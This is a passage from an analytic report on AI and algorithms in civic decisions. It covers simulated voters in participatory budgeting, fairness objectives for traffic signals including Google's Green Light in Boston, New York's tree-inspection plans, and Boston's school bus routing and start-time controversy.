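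This is less reassuring than it sounds, because under equal shares cheap projects need so few supporters that many of them win whoever votes. When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80% of the voters and added no models, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. Such a stable rule reduces the effect of the models' mistakes, but it would also reduce how much a city could gain from accurately simulating residents who don't vote.

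The researchers found that models could restore some winning projects that low turnout had removed, especially when the models voted in place of people with little interest in politics. But everyone in this test had voted, and the researchers treated people as absent if their survey answers suggested they might abstain. Real non-voters may be harder to predict.

The Borda count can also tolerate some errors. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a Harvard lecture by one of the WeBuildAI researchers, gives an informal version of a theorem that if two options' true scores are far enough apart, random errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse their order. The theorem doesn't cover errors that favour one side. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents would rather repair pavements than plant trees. If a model gets a random 20% of people on each side wrong, pavements still win with 560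 predicted votes. If it gets 20% of the pavement supporters wrong and nobody else, pavements get 480 votes and lose, even though the model made 120 mistakes instead of 200. Qwen's errors about Republicans were one-sided in this way, and a voting rule can't detect such errors from the predicted votes alone.

Voting rules are more useful against another problem, that the same people may lose again and again. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studied rules for long series of decisions, including some that give more weight to voters who have rarely got their way. When people missed votes, the outcomes became less proportional and some voters went longer without a result they supported. Giving each voter a personal model that voted only when that voter was absent typically made outcomes about as fair as with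 full turnout.

A city can also leave the voting to residents and use AI to design the rule that turns their votes into a budget. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had a language model write such rules as computer code. They scored each rule on total benefit to voters, with a penalty for unfairness, and asked for new versions based on the best ones. On more than 600 real budget votes from North America and Europe, the resulting rules generally produced more total benefit than existing proportional rules and were about as fair. This approach is easier to defend than simulating voters, because a council can read and debate a rule before adopting it. But a good record on past votes protects a small group less than the mathematical guarantee of equal shares does.

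### Past choices and future ones

The argument for letting models vote assumes that people's past choices predict their future ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking people which of two made-up patients should receive a kidney. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already linked changed answers to questions that people found difficult. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

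Some of these changes are noise from tiredness or inattention, but people also change their minds for good reasons. A model can't easily separate the two using choices alone. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. When one of the Pittsburgh staff wrote her own scoring rule, she favoured poorer areas. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of real deliveries and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, but the charity could not have known her preference without asking her.

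The best reply is that officials are inconsistent too. Building the models showed the Pittsburgh staff that they disagreed about which organisations to favour, and a model at least applies the same weights every day. A city could also question residents again each year and send close cases to an employee, since people waver most on those. This approach seems good enough for routine choices between similar repairs, but it is a poor basis for decisions unlike any that residents have judged, such as which streets to protect in a flood.

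### Whether a predicted vote counts as consent

Even if a model could predict every resident's vote perfectly, its predictions would not mean that residents had consented. If your neighbour takes your ladder because he correctly predicts that you would lend it to him, he still hasn't asked you. Consent is something a person does, and it gives them a chance to refuse, bargain or ask about the purpose of a request.

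The Pittsburgh participants knew what their models were for and helped to build them, which is a form of consent, much like a shareholder appointing a proxy. People whose votes a language model infers from their age and education have not given that consent. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a system that learns how each affected group values different outcomes and then picks a compromise. The system can learn from scores that the groups provide, but it also accepts synthetic scores, so a group could be counted as represented even though nobody asked its members.

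Another problem with having models vote for people who don't vote is that some of them abstain on purpose. Majumdar and colleagues say that AI representation would be irrelevant or even unwanted for such people, and that their aim is to help those who want to take part but face barriers. But one of the barriers they study is distrust of institutions, and residents who distrust the city may be the least likely to want its software to vote for them. Simulated voters could also far outnumber real ones. If Aarau had added models for just half of the residents who didn't vote on its budget, there would have been about six models for every voter.

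Defenders of the method can reply that cities never get individual consent for routine decisions, such as the order in which crews clear fallen trees. A dispatcher who consults predicted preferences is also probably better informed than one who doesn't. This is a good argument for using predictions as evidence, as a city would use a survey, but it doesn't justify counting them as votes. To do that, the city needs residents' permission, either from each person who appoints a model or, less directly, from an elected council that adopts the system openly and can end it.

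### Checking and withdrawing a model

Permission means little if people can't see what their model does. The Pittsburgh graphs showed how many points a model gave for each feature, and participants could reject a model that had learned a rule they disagreed with. But eight of the 23 participants left before the session for checking models, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed, and their models still voted in the final test.

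Language models are harder to check because they don't have eight visible weights, and asking one to explain itself may not help. When Cai and colleagues asked three models to give a reason before answering, 21% to 35% of the answers differed from those the models gave without explaining. The explanation a resident reads may therefore not account for the vote the model would have cast without it.

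Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the model that represents them, including its code and data. Otherwise, a government could use detailed political profiles to monitor or manipulate the people it claims to represent. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that people who trust their model may stop following the issues and so become less able to notice when it gets something wrong. One alternative proposed in the thesis is to model elected representatives from their public records, which would not require a profile of every citizen.

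A city could make checking easier by regularly sending residents a statement that lists a few recent cases and how their model voted. Residents could then correct the model, vote on a case themselves or withdraw. Withdrawal is simple when each person has a separate model, as in Pittsburgh, because the city can delete it. It is much harder when a single language model has learned from everyone's answers, as in the Brazilian study, because deleting one person's data doesn't remove what the model learned from it. A city that wants to promise to let residents withdraw should therefore build separate models from the start.

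## Setting the goal of traffic signals

A traffic signal with a 90-second cycle repeats it 960 times a day, so neither residents nor models of residents can sensibly vote on each change. The signal's effect on people depends mostly on the objective that engineers choose in advance. Signals are useful for comparing objectives because most gains and losses can be measured in the same unit, seconds of waiting.

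### How a signal divides time

A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as traffic in both directions on a main road and pedestrians crossing the side street. A cycle is one run through all the phases. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next.

A junction with two phases and a 90-second cycle has 80 seconds of green to share if each change of phase uses five seconds of amber and all-red. Engineers might give 50 seconds to the main road and 30 to the side street. A longer cycle wastes a smaller share of the time, since the changes take up 17% of a 60-second cycle but only 8% of a 120-second one. Engineers therefore lengthen cycles in heavy traffic, but a pedestrian who has just missed the green then waits longer. If the next junction is 200 metres away and cars travel at 10 metres a second, starting its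 green 20 seconds later lets them arrive on green, but cars going the other way may meet a red light.

The oldest signals follow a fixed schedule that engineers base on manual traffic counts. Others use detectors under the road to notice waiting cars, and adaptive signals adjust their timing to traffic across several junctions. Only 4–5% of American signals are adaptive, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*

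Two adaptive systems, SCOOT and SCATS, together control more than 60,000 junctions worldwide, according to *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). Their exact methods are trade secrets, but the paper reconstructs the main steps from published work. The software estimates what share of each phase's green time the traffic uses, and moves green time towards the phase with the highest share. It lengthens the cycle if the busiest lane in the network uses more than 92.5% of its green time, and shortens the cycle if the figure is below 87.5%. It also adjusts the offsets to favour the most congested stretch of road.

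Under another method, max-pressure control, each junction acts on its own. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, by Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), explains that the controller typically compares the queue waiting to enter a road with the queue already on it, and gives green to the phase with the biggest difference, or pressure. If 12 cars are waiting to enter a road where two are already queued, the pressure is 10. If 15 are waiting to enter a road where 11 are queued, the pressure is four, so the 12 cars go first. This method gets the most traffic through a network under some simplifying assumptions, such as unlimited room for queues. But a single car on a quiet side street creates little pressure however long it waits.

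Learning controllers don't need a hand-written rule. In reinforcement learning, software tries many timings, usually in a simulation, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually learns which timings score well. The reward expresses the objective, so if it counts only cars, the software doesn't learn to take into account how long pedestrians wait.

### Five objectives for one junction

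Suppose engineers consider moving some green time from a main road to a street with a pedestrian crossing and a bus route. In each cycle, 50 cars carrying an average of 1.2 people each would wait six seconds longer. The 35 people on a bus and 20 pedestrians at the crossing would each wait eight seconds less.

- Change in vehicle delay: 50 × 6 − 1 × 8 = 292 seconds more.
- Change in person-delay: 50 × 1.2 × 6 − 35 × 8 − 20 × 8 = 80 seconds less.

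An engineer would make the change to minimise person-delay, but not to minimise vehicle delay. To compare other objectives, we also need to know how long people wait now. Say each car waits 30 seconds, the bus 40 and each pedestrian 70.

| Objective | Now | After the change | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest vehicle stops | 51 stops | 51 stops | Tie |
| Least total vehicle delay | 1,540 seconds | 1,832 seconds | Now |
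| Least person-delay | 4,600 seconds | 4,520 seconds | After |
| Shortest longest wait | 70 seconds | 62 seconds | After |
| Most even delay (gap between longest and shortest wait) | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | After |

Minimizing person-delay applies the sum rule to people, and minimizing the longest wait is a version of the worst-off rule. Counting people is easier to defend than counting vehicles, since a bus passenger's time matters as much as a driver's. But the result is close. With 25 people on the bus instead of 35, the two plans would have equal person-delay, and with 1.5 people in each car, the change would add 10 seconds of person-delay. A city that guesses these numbers could easily pick the wrong plan by its own standard. The change would also lose a vote, because 60 people in cars would wait longer and only 55 others would gain.

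Minimising the longest wait protects the pedestrians in this example, but at another junction it could stop a full bus for one driver who has been waiting slightly longer. If the goal is to equalise delays, engineers can get closer to it by lengthening the shortest waits, without helping anyone.

Some cities use traffic signals to slow drivers down. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, signals on two streets stay red until a vehicle approaches and turn green much earlier for drivers within the speed limit, according to *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026). The city credits them with a dramatic drop in crashes and injuries. Portland, Oregon, uses a similar system late at night and says that the average speed at the first junction it tested fell from 39 miles per hour to the limit of 30. These are the cities' own early results, but they show why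 a city should be careful with software designed only to reduce stops, which could recommend removing red lights that engineers added to slow drivers down.

### Counting people in Melbourne

Researchers have mostly designed learning-based signal controllers to serve vehicles. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on controllers that learn to run several junctions. They found only two whose reward counted anything but vehicles, and one of these had the same lead author as the review. The most common reward was based on the length of the vehicle queue.

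The Melbourne researchers built a controller whose reward at each moment is

reward = −(people in delayed vehicles + pedestrians waiting to cross)

A vehicle counts as delayed when it moves at less than 5 kilometres per hour. The formula weights each group, but the researchers set both weights to one, so a pedestrian counts as much as a driver or a bus passenger. Adding up the score over time approximates total person-delay, though it ignores people in cars moving slowly but above the threshold, at 10 kilometres per hour for example.

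For each half-cycle, the controller chooses one length of 30 to 70 seconds for all the junctions to share, and one of 49 ways to split the green time at each junction. With three junctions, that makes about 4.8 million combinations (49 × 49 × 49 × 41), too many to learn about one by one. The software therefore scores each choice separately, which takes only 188 scores. The controller can't choose a green shorter than 10 seconds, even if it would earn a higher reward.

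In a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street, the controller produced less person-delay than eight rival controllers under all seven traffic conditions tested, with 20 runs per condition. The improvement over the best rival was 2.75% when traffic was close to the road's capacity and at least 10.2% in the other conditions. Better timing helps less on a full road because the number of lanes limits how many cars can get through.

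Some of the baselines were easy to beat. In the simulated rush hour, pedestrians waited five minutes on average under a fixed plan based on traffic volumes, compared with 72 seconds under the new controller. Few real cities would tolerate a five-minute wait, so the improvement over that plan is weak evidence of what Melbourne would gain.

When traffic was close to capacity, the average vehicle waited 218 seconds and the average pedestrian 42 under the best rival learning controller. The new controller cut the wait to 192 seconds for vehicles but raised it to 63 for pedestrians. Total person-delay fell by 2.75%, while pedestrians waited 50% longer. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because there are many more people in vehicles than on foot.

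They describe their method as fair because it treats every traveller equally. That is one reasonable meaning of fairness, and far better than leaving pedestrians out. But if every traveller's time counts equally, the larger group usually gets the green light, and pedestrians are most outnumbered on the roads that are already worst to walk along.

The method also requires the number of people in each vehicle, which is available in the simulation but would have to be measured on a real street. Zhang and colleagues suggest sensors for cars, passenger counts for buses, and Bluetooth scanners for pedestrians. A Bluetooth scanner would miss a child without a phone, so a controller that relied on it would again undercount people on foot.

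### Making delays more even

*FairSCOSCA* takes a more modest approach by adding fairness to the kind of adaptive system cities already use. Riehl and colleagues tried two changes. The first gives less extra green to the busiest phase the longer vehicles at the red light have been waiting. The second helps a vehicle that arrives just after its light has turned red. The controller ends the other phase a few seconds early, gives those seconds to the waiting vehicle's phase, and returns them to the other phase in the next cycle.

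The researchers measured fairness in four ways: the Gini coefficient of delays, the longest delay, total travel time and average delay. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone waits equally long and approaches 1 if one person does all the waiting. The last two mainly measure efficiency, and usually rank plans the same way if the same vehicles make the same trips.

The table shows averages from 20 simulations of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany.

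| | Standard system | Counting waiting time | Switching early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Longest delay | 878 seconds | 852 seconds | 808 seconds |
| Total travel time | 326 hours | 314 hours | 331 hours |
| Average delay | 127 seconds | 114 seconds | 129 seconds |

Counting waiting time improved all four measures, so fairness required no trade-off. Switching early cut the longest delay by 8% but raised average delay by 1% and total travel time by 1.5%. If these figures are right, a city could shorten the longest waits with almost no added delay for everyone else.

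The falls of 26 and 70 seconds in the longest delay could easily be chance, because the longest delay varied a great deal between simulations, with a standard deviation of 323 seconds under the standard system. The study also reports average delays separately for vehicles that started on the main road and on side roads, and there both new versions have longer average delays than the standard system. With early switching, these averages are 169 and 167 seconds, but the reported average for all vehicles is 129 seconds. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or measure something different.

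The Gini coefficient can also mislead. If two drivers wait 10 and 50 seconds, the coefficient is 0.33. If both wait a minute longer, it falls to 0.11, which looks fairer although both drivers are worse off. Cities should therefore never use it alone. Riehl and colleagues report the other measures too, but all four cover only vehicles, so they leave out the time pedestrians spend waiting.

### Google's Green Light in Boston

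Boston has the best-documented recent use of AI for signals. Since 2024, the city has used Green Light, a free service that works out each signal's current timing from the movements of phones in traffic and suggests small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former chief of streets, describes the results in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*.

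Boston made the suggested changes at more than a quarter of its 900 signals. Delay fell by an average of 13% at the modified junctions, and by 27% at several busy ones in the Back Bay neighbourhood. But the city reversed the changes at about a third of the modified locations because they didn't help or made things worse, which left roughly one signal in six with a timing the software suggested. Some of the gains came from discovering broken detectors and misconfigured signals, which good maintenance might also have found.

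Green Light doesn't connect to the signals, so an engineer has to approve and make each change. The engineer's review matters because the software sometimes gets complicated junctions wrong and doesn't account for everyone who uses them. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a junction near a train station, where a longer signal cycle might improve traffic flow but would make pedestrians, the main users of the street, wait longer. Engineers have to notice this and decide whether the change is worth it.

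Boston has a fixed rule that pedestrians get at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot (14-metre) street, however much traffic is waiting. That is enough time for someone walking at 2.25 feet per second, well below a typical pace. Franklin-Hodge argues that a smarter AI could not simply solve such trade-offs between pedestrians and traffic, because they are choices about values.

Scientific American reports that engineers in Manchester, England, also often ignored the software's advice because they had timed signals to help buses or keep traffic out of residential areas. The software's only objective at the time was to reduce stops for personal vehicles. Google had chosen test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, bike lanes and busy crossings, so early results came from places where that objective did the least harm.

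### How good the evidence is

Google's own figures look better than Boston's. *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023) reports a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are maximums, so they don't show the effect at a typical junction. Google based them on a comparison of traffic before and after its tests in 2022 and 2023, and estimated emissions as if all vehicles were of one type. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) repeated the figures a year and a half later, when the service was running in 18 cities. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *We're reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google* also quotes Google's figures and gives none of its own.

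Boston brought in another company, the traffic data firm INRIX, to help evaluate its signal changes. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the evaluation with INRIX found an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions. According to the city's web page *Project Green Light*, INRIX, Google and the city's own traffic centre evaluate the changes together. This is better than relying on Google alone, but Google and the city have a stake in the result. The delay and stop figures also don't measure the effects on pedestrians.

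Comparing traffic before and after a change can also exaggerate the benefit. The software looks for junctions with unusually bad congestion, and some would have improved anyway once roadworks ended or the season changed. If a city reverses the changes that fail and averages only the ones it keeps, the average will exaggerate the benefit further. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan who works on a similar system, told Scientific American that results depend on the baseline. His system cut stops by up to 30% in a Michigan town, but he puts little weight on the figure because the old signal timings there were out of date.

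Lower emissions are even less certain. Faster driving may lead people to drive more, and congestion causes only about 2% of American transport emissions, according to a Congressional Budget Office report that Scientific American cites.

An independent evaluation would be fairly easy. A city could take 100 junctions with a suggested change, retime a random half, and have a university measure delays for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians at all 100. Vancouver has time to do this, since its pilot began in July 2026 and runs to the end of 2027. So far the plan is for Google to measure whether its own suggestions worked, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

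### Weights or fixed limits

A city that wants to protect pedestrians, or any other group, can set a fixed limit that the software may not break, such as Boston's 20 seconds, or give the group more weight in the objective, as in Fusion, a system developed with London's transport authority. Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* says the older SCOOT system was struggling to work well for everyone. Kurrant's *Greater Manchester deploys adaptive traffic control to advance Bee Network goals* reports that Fusion can treat buses, cyclists, pedestrians and lorries separately and weight them to match the city's policy. Someone still has to turn a policy such as "put buses first" into a number.

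Giving pedestrians' delay more weight may not be enough to get them across a busy road. If stopping a line of cars for six seconds would save one pedestrian 60 seconds, and each car carries 1.2 people, then each car adds 7.2 person-seconds of delay. A signal that minimizes total weighted delay would keep the pedestrian waiting if there were at least nine cars and the pedestrian had a weight of one, or at least 26 cars with a weight of three. On a road where 40 cars are always approaching, the pedestrian would keep waiting with either weight. A rule that nobody waits more than 90 seconds would protect the pedestrian regardless of the number of cars.

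A limit can rule out the plan with the least total delay, and a shorter limit will do so more often. Stopping those 40 cars, for example, would add 288 seconds of person-delay to save the pedestrian 60. A limit also applies even when it holds up three full buses for one person. And it does nothing for people whose waits fall below it, since a signal that makes everyone wait 89 seconds meets a 90-second limit. A weight gives engineers a reason to shorten those waits too.

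Limits can also conflict with one another. If a junction has four phases, each with at least 20 seconds of green and five seconds for the change, the cycle lasts at least 100 seconds. A pedestrian who can cross in only one phase and just misses it then waits at least 80 seconds. The city can't also promise a maximum wait of 60 seconds unless it changes the phases or narrows the street.

A fixed limit is right for making sure people have enough time to cross safely, which a city shouldn't trade away because many drivers are in a hurry. It is probably also right for very long waits, which tempt people to cross on red. Weights are better for ordinary waits, where it can be reasonable for one group to wait a few seconds longer so that another waits a few seconds less.

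Limits are also much easier for residents to check. Residents can time a crossing to see whether it gives them 20 seconds, but they can't tell from the kerb whether their weight in the software is one or three. A council that wants both limits and weights should publish the weights and, before it votes, ask engineers how many seconds each proposed limit would add for drivers and bus passengers.

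## Dividing city services between neighbourhoods and families

When a city divides inspectors between boroughs or sets each school's start time, the same people can lose out for years, whereas a driver who loses ten seconds at one junction may gain them back at the next. In New York and Boston, researchers used software to look for cheaper and fairer ways to make these decisions. They found plans that did better than the existing arrangements on most of what they measured, but neither city has put them into practice.

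### Promising a response time

A service level agreement is a city's published promise to respond to a type of request within a set time. San Francisco and Philadelphia, for example, aim to repair potholes within three days 90% of the time. New York's parks department promises to respond to reports of illegal tree damage within eight days and to reports of hazardous trees within 14. Liu and Garg found in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024) that the department usually inspects hazardous trees sooner than illegal damage, which is sensible but the reverse of what it promises. They also found that it misses both targets for many requests.

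A city can base its response-time targets on past performance. Houston sets each target at a level that its departments' records suggest they can meet 90% of the time. Such targets are realistic, but they make past priorities official, whether or not anyone would choose them today. Politicians can instead announce the response times they would like, but they may promise more than staff can deliver.

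Liu and Garg started from the parks department's decisions about how many inspectors to give each borough and how much priority to give each type of request. These decisions largely determine how long people wait. A city can therefore compare ways of dividing its inspectors, pick one, and promise the response times it expects from that choice.

### Putting a cost on waiting

To compare plans, Liu and Garg gave each type of request in each borough a cost:

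cost per request = priority weight × (share inspected × median delay in days + share not inspected × 100)

A request that nobody inspects counts as much as one that waits 100 days. The researchers chose the priority weights in consultation with the department: 10 for hazards, 8 for illegal tree damage and tree removal, and 4 for pruning and root damage.

In 2019, Staten Island did better than Queens on delay alone, with a median of one day for the hazard reports that inspectors reached, compared with 1.5 days in Queens. But inspectors reached only 70% of reports on Staten Island, compared with 84% in Queens. Staten Island's cost was therefore higher, at 10 × (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 100), or 307, compared with 173 for Queens.

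The study then measures two losses. The efficiency loss applies the sum rule, adding up the cost of all requests across the city with extra weight for dangerous trees. The equity loss is the gap in cost between the best-served and worst-served boroughs, added up over all six types of request. For hazards in 2019, Queens had the lowest cost and Staten Island the highest, with a gap of 134.

The researchers simulated plans using 75,076 requests from 2019. For each day, the simulation used the same number of inspections as the department had carried out and divided them according to the plan being tested. It also occasionally dropped some waiting requests, as inspectors do when they have too many. Software tried thousands of plans, using earlier results to decide what to try next. The researchers then tested the best plans on later years, leaving out 2020 because of a tropical storm.

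The table compares three of these plans with what the department actually did, which counts as 1. Lower is better.

| Plan | Efficiency loss, 2019 | Equity loss, 2019 | Efficiency loss, 2022 | Equity loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Most equitable | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Balanced | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On the 2019 data, the balanced plan had 1% more efficiency loss than the most efficient plan but 46% less equity loss. All three plans also beat the department's record in 2021 and 2022, though their ranking changed. In 2021, the plan designed to be the most equitable also had the lowest efficiency loss.

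### Why equity cost so little

Making inspections more equitable required little loss of efficiency, mainly because the existing arrangement was far from efficient. Leaving many dangerous trees uninspected in one borough makes the city's service less efficient overall and widens the gap between boroughs, so fixing this improves both efficiency and equity. The balanced plan moves only about 3% of inspections from one borough to another, so most of the improvement probably comes from changing which requests inspectors deal with first.

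Equity would require a larger loss of efficiency in a city whose boroughs had very different problems and too few inspectors. If every borough had the same mix of requests, the most efficient plan would already treat them alike. If there were enough inspectors to reach every tree quickly, efficiency and equity would also conflict little. When Liu and Garg gave the simulated department 25% more inspections, the conflict became much smaller.

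The results also depend on the priority weights. With the chosen weights, the most equitable plan had 13% more efficiency loss than the most efficient one. If every type of request had the same weight, the difference would be 0.4%. If the researchers squared the weights, so that hazards counted 100 and pruning 16, it would be 32%. With equal weights, all three plans would also have 2–3% more efficiency loss than the department's actual inspections. The claim that the department could be more efficient therefore depends on agreeing that a dangerous tree matters much more than an overgrown one.

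### What the smaller gap hides

The balanced plan inspects more hazards in every borough by giving up most pruning requests.

| Share of requests inspected, 2019 | Hazards: actual | Hazards: balanced | Pruning: actual | Pruning: balanced | Root damage: actual | Root damage: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 82% | 95% | 85% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Brooklyn | 86% | 99% | 17% | 16% | 66% | 26% |
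| Manhattan | 73% | 97% | 86% | 28% | 15% | 99% |
| Queens | 84% | 99% | 24% | 7% | 64% | 11% |
| Staten Island | 70% | 99% | 38% | 12% | 69% | 18% |

Pruning service gets worse in every borough, yet the gap between boroughs shrinks from about 254 to 70 by the study's formula. This is because the Bronx and Manhattan used to get good service and now get nearly the same poor service as the other boroughs. For root damage, the gap more than doubles, from about 155 to 361, because almost every request in Manhattan gets inspected, but few do in the other boroughs. The overall equity loss still falls because service becomes much more even for other types of request.

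This may be a good trade, since a falling tree can kill someone and an overgrown one rarely does. But a Bronx council member who saw only the 55% fall in equity loss would not know that the borough was about to lose most of its pruning inspections. Liu and Garg acknowledge the problem and note that policymakers who dislike this result can change the objective, though other requests would then face longer delays. Raising the 100-day penalty doesn't help, because it penalises missed hazards even more heavily and so shifts more inspections away from pruning. A penalty that rises with the share of missed requests might work better. The department told the researchers that it handles neglected requests in special periods with extra staff.

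A service level agreement can also mislead residents if it covers only the requests that inspectors reach. Under the balanced plan, the median delay for pruning in Queens is 16 days, but inspectors never reach 93% of the requests. If the city published only the median delay, most people who asked for pruning would expect an inspection that never happens. The city should promise to respond to a stated share of all requests, or at least say how many it expects to drop.

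Boroughs are also large, and Queens alone accounted for 40% of requests in 2019, so equal service between boroughs can hide big differences within one. The measured delay starts when someone reports a tree, so residents still wait longer overall in places that are slow to report problems. The researchers say a city could add estimated reporting delays to the model.

The parks department was already rewriting its service level agreements and centralising control of its staff when the researchers presented their work in 2024. It has not finished the rewrite or incorporated the findings. Liu and Garg say the department appreciated seeing how limited resources affect different areas and types of request, but that adopting the plans would require further work on regulations, travel between boroughs and support within the organisation. The savings have only been simulated, and nobody knows how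 much of them the department would achieve in practice with real inspectors.

### Fifty fewer buses in Boston

Boston's school district had a similar problem with buses. In 2016 it spent $120 million taking nearly 30,000 students to about 230 schools. In 2017 it held a competition to find a better system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both phases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

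Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain how the team's software draws the routes:

1. Assign each student to a stop within an allowed walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. Connect each school's stops into trips. Produce several sets of trips, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
3. Choose one set for each school so that buses can go on to serve other schools.
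4. Link the trips into a schedule for each bus.

The third step matters because the cheapest trips for one school may be so long that the bus can't reach another school in time. In the team's tests, producing two sets of trips per school and choosing between them improved the results by 20%.

The software produced routes that could serve Boston with 530 buses instead of 650. To make the change easier, the district removed only 50 in the first year. This saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* reports that staff still adjust the routes by hand. The district also learned that shorter walks for younger children would cost little, so it changed its half-mile limit, and most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile to their stop, according to K-12 Dive.

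### A new timetable for 125 schools

School start times affect bus costs because one bus can serve a school at 7:30, another at 8:30 and a third at 9:30. In 1990 Boston adopted a policy of rotating start times every five years, but it never enforced the policy and the times barely changed. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. Most high schools started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor sleep and worse health among teenagers.

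The MIT team estimated how easily the same buses could serve each pair of schools at each combination of start times. It then combined bus costs with the district's other aims:

total cost = weight₁ × bus costs + weight₂ × early high school starts + weight₃ × late elementary finishes + …

Trying every timetable for 125 schools would take far too long. The software instead took a few schools at a time, found their best start times while keeping the others fixed, and repeated this until the total stopped falling.

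The district chose its aims after surveys and meetings that began in 2016. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00 and fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00. It also wanted to prioritize schools with many special education students, put transport savings into classrooms, and treat families fairly. According to The Regulatory Review, the district considered another aim, "minimizing overall change in the system", but did not choose it.

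| | Existing timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | About 54% |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |

White students were more likely than students in other large racial groups to have the popular 8:00 to 9:00 starts, and the plan would have raised the share of students with those starts to about 54% in every group. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the plan would have saved another $12 million a year but changed start times at 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour.

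The School Committee, which governs the district, voted on December 6, 2017. WBZ NewsRadio's *Boston Public Schools Not Changing School Times* (2017) reports that the committee approved the new times, but according to Bertsimas and colleagues, it voted unanimously for a policy listing the aims that future timetables should meet. The district released each school's times the next day, as GBH reported in *Boston's New School Start Times* (2017), so most families learned how the policy would affect them only after the vote.

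Under the plan, some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, and about 80 testified against it, according to The Regulatory Review. On December 22 the district withdrew the plan but kept the new bus routes.

### Why Boston's timetable failed

Superintendent Tommy Chang blamed the scale of the changes, writing to families that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Families had about nine months' notice. Officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). Younger children would then have finished school earlier, so many parents would have had to pay for more after-school care.

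But a large, fast change can succeed. In 2021, San Francisco changed the times of all 133 of its schools, using new software from a team that included two of the Boston researchers. This saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. The district settled the times by April, only months before the school year began. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. A student analysis from Georgia Tech (2023) also found that families were, on average, more satisfied than not, though African American families gave below-average scores.

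San Francisco had two advantages that Boston lacked. UVA Darden, the business school where one of the researchers works, explains that a new state law required later starts and that the schools were about to reopen after teaching online during the pandemic. Parents couldn't simply demand the old timetable, and many had already lost their old routines. San Francisco's experience therefore shows that families can accept a big change, but it doesn't show that better software or consultation would have saved Boston's plan.

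A second explanation is that privileged families blocked a fairer plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes a photo of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. Ito, an MIT professor, had co-signed an article criticising the plan but later came to see it as better overall. He suspects that families who would have gained from the plan followed the issue less closely. The district's survey had a related weakness, because fewer people responded at schools with more disadvantaged students.

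This explanation is incomplete, because the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan. They argued that poorer families would find it harder to adjust because their lives are less flexible. Karp, in *BPS Parent*, adds that the plan made start times more equal partly by giving more elementary schools the unpopular 7:15 start. The district had measured how evenly it distributed good start times, but not how much a bad one would burden each family. A parent paid by the hour loses wages by leaving work early, while a salaried parent may lose little. Giving every group the same share of 7:15 starts can therefore still burden some groups more than others.

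Poor consultation also played a part. The district reached about 10,000 people and held 17 meetings, but it mostly asked what people wanted in general and did not show families how different aims would affect their own school. Karp, whose daughter has complex medical needs, writes that the advisory council for special education parents heard about the policy only two days before the announcement. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that after the start times were announced, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but not recalculating a single school's time.

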